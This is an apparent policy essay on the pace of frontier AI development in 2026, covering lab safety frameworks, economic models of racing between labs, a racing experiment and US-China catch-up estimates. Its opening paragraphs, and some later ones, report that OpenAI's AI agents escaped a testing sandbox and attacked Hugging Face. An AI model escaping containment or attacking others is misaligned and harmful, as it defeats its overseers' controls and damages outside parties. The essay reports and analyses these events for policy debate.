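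OpenAI has also slowed down, under more pressure. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied the pace of its work to new safeguards. This followed an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. The new monitoring adds a compute overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time because its AI agents had again escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

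A leader loses less of its lead by being careful when its closest rival also slows down. One of StanislavKrym's readers guessed that safety problems had delayed OpenAI about as much as Anthropic was delayed, so neither would have lost ground to the other. This took no agreement between them, but a company can't count on its rival having an accident. OpenAI also still caught up with Anthropic on November 17, despite its pauses.

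### Policies that depend on rivals

Companies have also said in advance how their restraint would depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have effective safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. At the "Critical" level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. OpenAI classifies a model by what it can do, regardless of how close the competition is.

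However, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions, which *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes in full. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this exception soon after OpenAI announced it.

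A company with a long lead would have little use for this exception, because no rival could yet release a comparably dangerous system. OpenAI's restraint is therefore strongest while it is ahead and can weaken once a less careful rival catches up, much as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

The argument for such an exception is reasonable where the danger is misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second model with the same ability adds less risk than the first did. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because a second model that its developer can't control is a new danger whatever the first one is doing.

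The framework was still in use in autumn 2026, although OpenAI had begun rewriting it in August. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model to the public within about a week, so it must have judged its safeguards sufficient. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

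An older promise, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, covers the opposite situation, in which OpenAI is behind. OpenAI said it worried that the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, could become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

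In the racing model's terms, OpenAI was promising an *e* of almost zero toward a rival it approved of. If the rival believed the promise, it could choose complete safety with hardly any lead over OpenAI. Such a promise, if credible, would help the leader more than several more months of lead.

The Charter's promise to step aside would be hard to rely on today. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, and would settle the details case by case. Two companies are exchanging first place every few weeks, so it is also unclear when one would count as coming close to AGI before the other. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Euronews (2026) noted that the company's new principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), did not mention stepping aside.

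Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop regardless of its rivals if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Short of that, he considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Johnson understood him to mean that Anthropic would not pause while competitors overtook it. So the company will accept a delay of weeks on its own, but it wants others to join in before it delays much longer.

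### The case for being ahead

Some people want a careful company to lead for reasons that have little to do with using the lead as time for safety work. OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the effects of AGI, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Amodei makes a similar case, which he calls "Race to the Top", for Anthropic. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee AI better if it sees detailed analyses of the risks. Good practices also attract staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice.

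A leading company may also influence the law. Constantin reports that Amodei listed Anthropic's role in SB 53, a California AI safety law, among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. Amodei also points out that after Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, the White House encouraged similar steps across the industry, though he doesn't show that Anthropic's commitment led to this.

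OpenAI's documents contain some evidence of copying. In a footnote to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy. In the next footnote, it credits Meta with informing its own criteria for which risks to track. Meta was not the leading developer in April 2025, so a company apparently doesn't need to be first for others to borrow its ideas.

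That supports an objection by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic pushes others to race when it races to the frontier to set an example there, and that it could set the example from second place. Amodei concedes much of this, accepting that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that the strategy still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz adds that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so the world would still not be safe if everyone copied them.

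Rivals can also ignore the example or exploit it. According to Constantin, Amodei said that competitors sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point for their own models. Companies have copied reports and criteria, which does little harm to their competitive position. Copying a delay of several weeks would do more harm, and OpenAI's second training pause followed an escape by its own agents.

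## Does a lead over China buy safety time while American firms race each other?

A longer American lead over China would not by itself make any American company slow down, because the companies would still be racing one another. People who want a longer lead often argue that it would make AI safer. In their view, a close race with China pushes companies to release models early and makes governments reluctant to regulate them, so a longer lead should relieve both pressures.

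### The case for a longer national lead

Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the United States should get far enough ahead of China to have time to make its AI systems safe. If the two countries are level at every stage, he said, it makes sense for both to keep pushing ahead, because the technology has so much economic and military value. The United States would also have to worry both that China might build unsafe systems and that it might use them to dominate. Opponents of American AI laws said that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and Amodei called this "absolutely correct". But with a two-year lead, he said, the United States might spend six months on safety and still be in front.

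A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Amodei thought the United States would need some of both, but speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so he wanted much of the lead to come from export controls.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries are likely to release models faster and skip prudent testing, and governments may hold off on regulating for fear of losing ground. In the better of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules.

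A quarter of today's national lead, the share in Amodei's example, would be one to two months. The leading American company could have had about as much time for safety work in autumn 2026 by using its own lead.

### Where a company would have to slow down

In this argument, export controls hold China back, the national lead grows, companies feel less hurried, legislators feel safer, and they pass a law that slows the companies down. Only the last step, the law, obliges companies to slow down. The policies Anthropic recommends in its paper, on chips, distillation and American exports, all come before that step. Even in the paper's better scenario, a few labs share the frontier, all of them American.

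Amodei's description of the market suggests that China is not American companies' main reason for hurrying, so a longer lead over China might not lead them to slow down without a law. He told ChinaTalk that the strength of a rival's model accounts for 80 to 90 percent of how much it matters as competition. The strongest rival models are American, so most of the commercial pressure on an American company should come from other American companies. In November 2026, OpenAI would presumably have caught up with Anthropic just as fast if the best Chinese model had been 18 months behind rather than six.

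By September 2026 Amodei himself was putting more emphasis on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and proposed three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Slowing American companies is a separate task in this plan, and Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

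Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critic of Amodei, agrees with him about the cause. Karpf calls a race among a few unregulated companies for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst outcomes. (Karpf's complaint is that Anthropic was winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so its chief executive should not be the one to set the pace.)

### A race with no foreign rival

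*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine how fast American companies would race if they had no Chinese competitors. In the model, three identical companies go through a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company always uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

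Delay helps in this model because safety researchers keep learning, so each level of capability is less dangerous if a lab reaches it later. Delay also adds danger, because the labs spend more months with each dangerous system. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance.

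A month of delay is worth a lot when the labs are moving fast, and less as they slow down. A lab stops slowing when *V* is too low to justify another month. Three factors set that threshold. The first is ordinary discounting, because money is worth more if it comes sooner. The second is that a lab ignores most of the danger it creates, since speeding up puts all three labs at risk but the lab counts only its own loss. The third is a contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes before the others.

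Together they give the condition at which racing labs settle:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *V* | Fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay | 8.3 percent at racing speed |
| *N* | Number of labs | 3 |
| *r* | Discount rate | 0.25 percent a month |
| *κ* | How strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of the prize | 0.075 per month |
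| *π* | The prize as a share of the industry's total value | 0.5 |

An example with one lab makes the condition easier to follow. Suppose each lab has a business worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and the winner gets another 3. Three evenly matched labs each have a one-in-three chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 2. If one lab finishes a month earlier than the others, its chance of winning rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its expected payoff. Getting its money a month sooner is worth another 0.25 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

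The lab counts only a third of the harm from its extra speed, so it will save the month unless doing so raises the industry's cumulative hazard by more than 8.25 percent, which is three times 2.75 percent. The formula gives the same threshold, as the sum of 0.75 percent from *Nr* and 7.5 percent from the contest.

Now suppose a common rule sets one speed for all three labs. If they all finish a month earlier, no lab's chance of the prize changes, and the labs together bear all of the added danger. Discounting is then the only reason to finish sooner, so the best rule for the labs as a group slows them until another month of delay adds just 0.25 percent in safety. A racing lab would accept a month's delay only for 33 times as much safety.

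| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |

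The research shares under a common rule look very small, but each lab's compute doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share eventually becomes a large amount of compute. For the same reason, moderate cuts add little delay. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the period only from 18 to 22 months.

Competing for the prize and ignoring the danger to others make each other worse. If labs competed but counted all the danger they created, the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent. If they ignored the danger to others but gained nothing from speed, it would be 12 percent. It reaches 75 percent only when labs do both, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm will accept three times as much hazard for any private gain.

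A longer lead over China would not remove either of these forces. Gan's model has no foreign rival, so it describes the most favorable case for the national lead, in which no Chinese developer could ever catch up. Even in that case, the three labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months.

### What one careful lab achieves

Gan also works out what happens if one lab slows down alone and the other two respond as suits them best.

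| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three used the careful lab's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 percent | 44 percent | 65 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 percent | 46 percent | 68 percent | 52 percent |

If only one lab goes as slowly as the common rule would require, the risk falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve with all three labs. By Gan's formulas, the rivals would finish after about 20 months and the slow lab about four years after them, with only a roughly 1 percent chance of winning the prize.

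The rivals slow a little, from 50 percent to 35, because one competitor is practically out of the contest, not because they are imitating it. Each of them already has nearly an even chance of winning and gains somewhat less from being early. But if the prize were smaller relative to the labs' other business, rivals would speed up when a lab slowed slightly.

Anthropic apparently holds a similar view. According to a commentary from Fudan University, the company reported that a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a joint pause, which would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by all three American labs would not be stable either, since each could still gain by speeding up again. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026 because it covers safety audits and leaves speed to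 each company.

### How much of the haste Gan assumed

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model. Gan took them from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, and assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. Gan then chose the strength of the contest, *κ*, so that labs in the model would choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong competition between American companies would have to be to produce an 18-month race, but it can't show that competition would produce one.

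A lead would have a fairly modest effect on a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that finished a year ahead of two level rivals would have a 55 percent chance, compared with 33 percent if all three were level. A two-month head start, about the longest company lead of autumn 2026, would raise its chance only to 37 percent. Many people in the industry probably believe that being first matters more than this, so domestic competition could plausibly sustain such a race, though Gan has not measured it.

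If real companies hurry partly because they fear Chinese developers, Gan's fitting method counts that fear as part of the domestic contest. Suppose half of the fitted strength were due to China, and an unassailable national lead removed it. In Gan's results for a contest half as strong, labs spend 8 percent of their compute on capability research, the period lasts 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. On that assumption, a national lead would help a great deal, but the risk would still be about eight times as high as under a common rule.

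The results also depend on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest matters less relative to the danger that each lab ignores. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the ignored danger are enough to make labs go at least as fast as Gan assumed, even without a contest. A common rule is slower than a race whatever the risk, but its benefit is 69 percentage points when the full-speed risk is 75 percent and 21 points when it is 25 percent.

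Labs in the model earn nothing until the end of the period, although customers use up to 95 percent of their compute. This could bias the results in either direction. Revenue from existing AI systems would make it easier for a real company to go slowly. But customers switch to whichever system is currently best, so a real company also loses money as soon as it falls behind.

The labs also choose a research share at the start and never change it. Since they are identical, one can get ahead only by choosing a different speed. The model therefore can't show how a company would react to being in second place.

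### An experiment with leaders and followers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this in an online game. They paired participants at random and asked each to act as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

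Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Two safe players got 1 point each and two unsafe players got 2 each. When an unsafe player faced a safe one, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6. But at the end, a winner who had always played unsafe faced the maximum risk of a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race, and one who had played unsafe half the time faced half that risk. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

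The researchers recruited 471 people and analyzed 338 of them, in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round. The results did not support either prediction the researchers had made before collecting data: that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60, and that a person's general taste for risk would affect their choices. Players chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time in both groups, and 64 percent of the time in a 10 percent group that the researchers added later.

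In the study's fullest statistical model, a player who had just played safe was more likely to switch to unsafe if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. The coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), which would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 65 percent. Falling one step behind had a smaller effect, with a coefficient of 0.296 (p = 0.048), which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 57 percent.

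The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is fragile. It appears only when both players have just chosen safe development. When a player has just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who are ahead are somewhat more likely to choose it again. The effect is no longer statistically significant if the model leaves out each player's first move, and its sign reverses in simpler models, perhaps because players who often choose unsafe development tend to get ahead that way. Since the researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on a p-value of 0.048. The evidence that players respond to an opponent's last move is stronger, although Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this association, too, may not be causal.

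The game differs greatly from a company's decision to delay a model. Players risked a few pounds of their own and could not harm anyone else, whereas much of the danger from AI falls on outsiders. The players had no boards, regulators or reputations to consider. Each saw exactly what the opponent had done, while a real company must guess how much safety work its rivals are skipping.

Every player also had only one opponent, so the experiment gives no direct evidence on what would happen if a second, more distant rival fell further back. A version with three players, one close behind the leader and one far behind, would test the argument for a national lead much better. If the players' response to an opponent's last move carries over to companies, it suggests that companies react mainly to rivals whose conduct they can see and whose products compete with theirs. For an American company, those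 are mostly other American companies.

### Could a rule exist without the lead?

A supporter of the national lead can accept all of this and still argue that, although the lead doesn't slow anyone down, no government would dare impose a common rule without it. In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that Western companies have a way to coordinate that the United States and China lack, because one law can bind all the companies and each then knows that the others must comply. He added that even the threat of a law often makes less responsible companies behave better. If a long national lead made that threat more believable, it could do some good before any law passed.

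Fear of China is a real obstacle. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Leavy (2026) objected to it in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Gan's results also suggest how much a national lead would help a government that had a common rule for its labs. If a Chinese developer were 12 months behind, at the bottom of the range that Anthropic hopes for, and kept going at full speed, American labs could extend the dangerous period by about 12 months before it passed them. Gan estimates that the best common rule with that limit would reduce the risk from 75 percent to 47 percent. A rule with no limit on delay would reduce it to 6 percent, so a longer national lead makes a common rule considerably more effective. Today's lead is shorter than 12 months, so a rule would achieve less now. Without any rule, the labs in the model would keep racing and use none of the 12 months.

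It is less certain that the lead has to come first. Around 2023, when American companies seemed to be years ahead of China, the United States did not limit how fast they could develop AI. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the models of that time posed little danger. Amodei himself thinks slowing down made little sense then, since researchers could have learned little about alignment from such weak systems.

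By September 2026 the American lead over China had shrunk to months, yet support for a slowdown had grown. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, both responded favorably to Amodei's plan. Amodei said he had changed his own mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both reasons concern the danger of the technology rather than the size of the lead. By November he was proposing principles for legislation, though the national lead had not grown. Executives can endorse a slowdown more easily than a government can impose one, but the growth in support suggests that visible danger may do more than a comfortable lead to make a common rule possible.

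A government with a short lead might also accept a rule that it thought would use up little of that lead. Parrack argues that the United States could limit the compute its labs use for research and still stay ahead, because it has so much more compute than China. In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project suggests starting with domestic regulation and trying to extend it to other countries later. It expects a domestic slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese companies draw on American models. If so, the United States could begin the slowdown with a shorter lead.

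## How long could the United States slow down before China caught up?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made a rough estimate that if every American developer stopped improving its models on the same day, the best Chinese developer would need about a year to catch up. Chinese models trail by four to eight months, but catching up would take longer because Chinese developers get part of their progress from American work and would have less to learn from it as they came closer. With reasonable changes to the assumptions, the estimate ranges from about 4 to 16 months. If the American companies only slowed down, China would take longer to catch up and might never do so.

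### Why catch-up time can be longer than the lag

A follower catches up through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Its own research continues whatever the leader does, but the gains from diffusion depend on how far ahead the leader is. A Chinese company that is far behind can distill a much stronger American model and copy methods it has never tried. Once it has nearly caught up, it can learn little more from the American model.

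*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) expresses this as a formula. Suppose the capability gap is *G*, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of it each month, and diffusion closes a share *d* of what remains each month. After the leader stops, the gap shrinks at a rate of *a* + *dG* a month.

That rate equals *d* times (*G* + *a*/*d*), so the sum *G* + *a*/*d* always shrinks in the same proportion, like a radioactive substance decaying. If the gap is *G*₀ when the leader stops, then after *t* months

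*G* + *a*/*d* = (*G*₀ + *a*/*d*) e^(−*dt*)

The follower draws level when *G* reaches 0, at a time *T*. Setting *G* to 0 and dividing both sides by *a*/*d* gives e^(*dT*) = 1 + *dG*₀/*a*. Gan writes *u* for *dG*₀/*a*, which is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. The catch-up time is then

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*d*

Nobody has measured *u* or *d*, so Gan works them out from the lag. A follower that stays a constant six months behind must be moving as fast as the leader, at *a* + *dG*₀ a month. At that speed it would cross the gap in *G*₀/(*a* + *dG*₀) months, which is the lag, *L*. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves only *u*:

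*T*/*L* = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

Without diffusion, catch-up time equals the lag, so the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 1. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on diffusion. If a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up, the ratio is 2, which requires a *u* of about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress and closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month.

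The table works through this example, with the gap set at 100 when the leader stops.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. A government that used all twelve months would have no lead left. To keep half of its present lead, it would have to restart in a little under four months.

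### How firm is the one-year estimate?

Gan derived the 80 percent from two of the AI Futures Project's judgments, the lag and the one-year catch-up. Anyone who accepts both must also accept that diffusion would supply 80 percent of Chinese progress, but the figure is not evidence for the one-year estimate. A one-year catch-up would require diffusion to supply 94 percent of Chinese progress if the lag is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight.

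There is little direct evidence on how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from diffusion. Anthropic fears that these companies will reach the frontier by 2028 unless the United States disrupts distillation and closes loopholes in its export controls. But the loopholes give Chinese companies chips for their own research, so only the worry about distillation suggests that diffusion plays a large role. *America First* relies on a rough estimate by Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, and admits not knowing how confident Leech would be in it.

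Gan also calculated catch-up times in a fuller version of the model, in which compute doubles every six months and better AI models speed up research. In each row below, the follower starts six months behind.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Speed of follower's own research, compared with the leader's at the same capability | Catch-up time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 81 percent | 13 percent | 12.0 months |
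| 61 percent | 27 percent | 9.1 months |
| 41 percent | 42 percent | 7.6 months |
| None | 71 percent | 6.0 months |
| None, with the leader's compute | 100 percent | 4.4 months |

In the last row, the follower catches up in less time than its lag because it has twice the compute the leader had when it did the same research six months earlier. Gan assumes that doubling compute makes research about 1.4 times as fast, so the follower needs only 4.4 months to do what took the leader six.

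The United States could therefore lose much of its room to slow down even if the measured lag stayed the same. If Chinese companies relied less on American models and more on their own research, they could remain six months behind on every benchmark while the time they needed to catch up fell from twelve months to seven or eight.

The lag is also uncertain. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at six to nine months. In the simple formula, the ratio of catch-up time to lag depends only on *u*, so if diffusion supplies 80 percent of Chinese progress, China would take about eight months to close a four-month lag and about sixteen to close an eight-month lag.

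These figures leave out theft, which would close the gap at once. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a national government, and that slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead when AI becomes more capable than people. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal or copy it overnight. The risk of theft is a good reason to spend the first months of a slowdown on security.

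### Slowing down without stopping

If the leader keeps moving at a speed *v* instead of stopping, it adds *v* to the gap each month, while the follower's own research removes *a* and diffusion removes *dG*. The gap then moves toward (*v* − *a*)/*d*, the level at which the additions and removals balance.

If *v* is at least as large as *a*, this level is zero or more and the follower never overtakes. A leader that moves more slowly than the follower's own research will eventually fall behind if both continue, although it might reach its goal before then. In the six-month example, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's full speed.

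| Leader's speed | Where the gap settles (100 at the start) | When the follower draws level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 100 | Never |
| Half speed | 37 | Never |
| A quarter | 6 | Never |
| A tenth | Below zero | About 16 months |
| Stopped | Below zero | 12 months |

At half speed, the leader never falls behind but still loses most of its lead. If the leader had to stop completely once the gap had settled at 37, the follower would need about seven months to catch up, rather than the original twelve.

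Gan's threshold is very low when expressed in compute. In the fuller model, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. The leader can therefore match that speed with less than 2 percent of its usual research compute, or 0.86 percent of all its compute. If it used only 0.5 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. Gan found that 0.06 percent was best for American labs with no foreign rival, but at that level China would pass them in under 14 months.

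Even if the United States stays ahead, a Chinese program running at full speed creates dangers of its own. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race. If American developers go as slowly as they can without losing the lead, the chance falls only to 72 percent. Holding capability research at 2.5 percent of compute, the best constant share, lowers it to 57 percent, and the Chinese program accounts for more than half of the remaining risk.

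A complete American stop for twelve months does better, with a 29 percent chance of catastrophe, because the companies move their research compute into safety work. In the 2.5 percent case, the freed compute goes to customers instead. If American companies spend 5 percent on capability research and 25 percent on safety, the chance of catastrophe is 41 percent. The slowdown helps much more if the companies use the freed compute for safety research.

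All of these percentages depend on the assumption that an American race with no foreign rival would carry a 75 percent risk. Gan also assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either one completes the transition to AI that outperforms the best human experts. If a Chinese program stayed dangerous after the United States succeeded, a stop would protect the world less.

### Compute as the larger advantage

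Parrack bases the case for slowing down on the United States' ninefold advantage in total compute, which will matter more as AI improves. People do most research today, and extra chips can't make up for a shortage of researchers. As models become able to do research themselves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas at once.

The gain in speed is smaller than the difference in chips, because some research has to happen in sequence. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes its research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart's when their models are equally good. This is close to the square root of 3.5, so Parrack and Gan make almost the same assumption about how much extra compute speeds up research.

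Suppose the Chinese lab has 100 units of compute and the American lab has 350, and the Chinese lab spends half of its compute on research. The American lab could match that with 50 units, about 14 percent of its compute, and use the other 300 for customers, safety and security. Parrack also suggests that the American lab could extend its lead by spending twice as much on research as the Chinese lab, which in this example would take 100 units and leave 250.

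Because of diffusion, an American lab that only matched the Chinese lab's own research would gradually lose its existing lead, although by Gan's threshold it would not be passed. Twice the research compute would make it about 1.4 times as fast. In the six-month example, where diffusion is strong, the gap would still shrink to about a tenth of its present size instead of growing. Parrack's plan to extend the lead works only if the United States also limits what China can copy.

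Parrack's figures also fit poorly with a one-year catch-up. If American research is 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, the Chinese lab's own research runs at about 53 percent of the American speed. Gan's twelve-month figure depends on that speed being only 13 percent. At 53 percent, interpolating between rows of Gan's table, a follower six months behind would catch up in about seven months. The minimum share of compute for capability research would also rise from under 1 percent to about 14 percent, if both labs normally spend half their compute on it.

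The two are consistent if Chinese labs are worse at research for reasons other than compute, such as weaker methods or fewer experts. Otherwise, a supporter of slowing down has to accept either that China depends heavily on American work or that it does more than half as well by itself. Seven to twelve months therefore seems a better estimate than twelve of how long the United States could stop.

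The other part of Parrack's argument concerns AI workers. Even if the two countries' models were about equally good, the United States could run nine times as many copies of them in its economy and armed forces. Parrack thinks this would be enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker from China. The advantage would grow if China put half of its compute into research. With 9 units of compute against 1, the United States could match China's half unit of research and have 8.5 left, 17 times China's remaining half. (This sum treats each country as a single developer.)

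The idea predates the current debate about pacing. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, and that the rest let the United States deploy AI widely, try more approaches and support several leading companies. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* made the comparison with "virtual employees", whose number depends directly on how many chips a country has.

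Chips only set an upper limit on how many AI workers a country can use, and China may put them to work sooner. Scott Alexander wrote in a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post that China was most likely to beat the United States at applications, particularly in hardware. He described China's strategy as accepting somewhat weaker models and installing them sooner in robots, drones and factories. Quality can also matter more than numbers. If one model can find a security flaw that another always misses, running nine copies of the weaker model doesn't help.

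*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that national totals are the wrong measure of the race, because China needs only one lab with enough compute to match the American frontier. CSIS judged that China had enough chips to match a leading American cluster of about 100,000 and perhaps to keep pace with clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. It added that training a single frontier model could require millions of chips by 2030, which would be harder for China to gather. This is a serious objection to relying on the ninefold ratio for research speed, and Parrack lists a version of it in which China pools its compute and the United States can't. It weakens the argument about AI workers less, because that argument depends on the national total.

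### What if export controls fail or the lead slips away?

Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed during a slowdown, so that Chinese research sped up while the United States was holding back. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that allowing large chip sales to China would cut the American advantage in newly added compute from 10 to 30 times to about twice. In the projection's most generous export scenario, China would add more compute than the United States.

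If the ratio of total compute also fell to 2, the United States could run only twice as many AI workers as China. If the ratio between individual labs fell in the same proportion, from 3.5 to about 0.8, a leading American lab would have less compute than its Chinese counterpart. China would then close a six-month lag in about 4.4 months, Gan's figure, or less.

Such a failure is quite possible. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes American policy as torn between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and considers a middle path more likely than either. Enforcement has been under strain. Croucher's *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (2026) notes that investigators have looked into whether chips belonging to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, reached China. Megaspeed denies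 that they did.

If export controls failed, the American lead would shrink whether or not American companies slowed down. Racing would delay China catching up, but it would leave less time for safety in the meantime. Chips also take time to ship, install and use, so a government that monitored sales could see the change coming and shorten the slowdown. The AI Futures Project proposes adjusting its limit on risk as evidence comes in, and relaxing it if China accelerates. A slowdown of fixed length would be much more vulnerable to failing controls than one that officials review every month or two.

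A government could also lose the lead by accident if it misjudged its position. The AI Futures Project responds that the United States can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. This works only if officials know how close China is. Public models show China's progress only after a delay, and a Chinese company could start keeping its best model secret. If officials needed two months to discover that a rival was close and companies needed another month to resume full-speed research, the United States could stop for nine months if China needed twelve to catch up, or for four months if China needed seven.

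If officials notice too late that China is catching up, the United States could still use its advantage in compute to retake the lead. An American lab that fell two months behind and then worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would draw level in a little over two months. It would probably take somewhat longer, because its weaker models would help less with research, but it could also learn from the Chinese leader, especially if the leader published its weights. A brief loss of first place is therefore less alarming, provided that China can't do anything decisive with a temporary lead and the United States still has its chip advantage.

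### What the cost of safety rules leaves out

Alexander's 2025 post made a simpler case that the United States could pursue safety without losing its lead. He looked at two state laws, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. All three would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test models for the ability to cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

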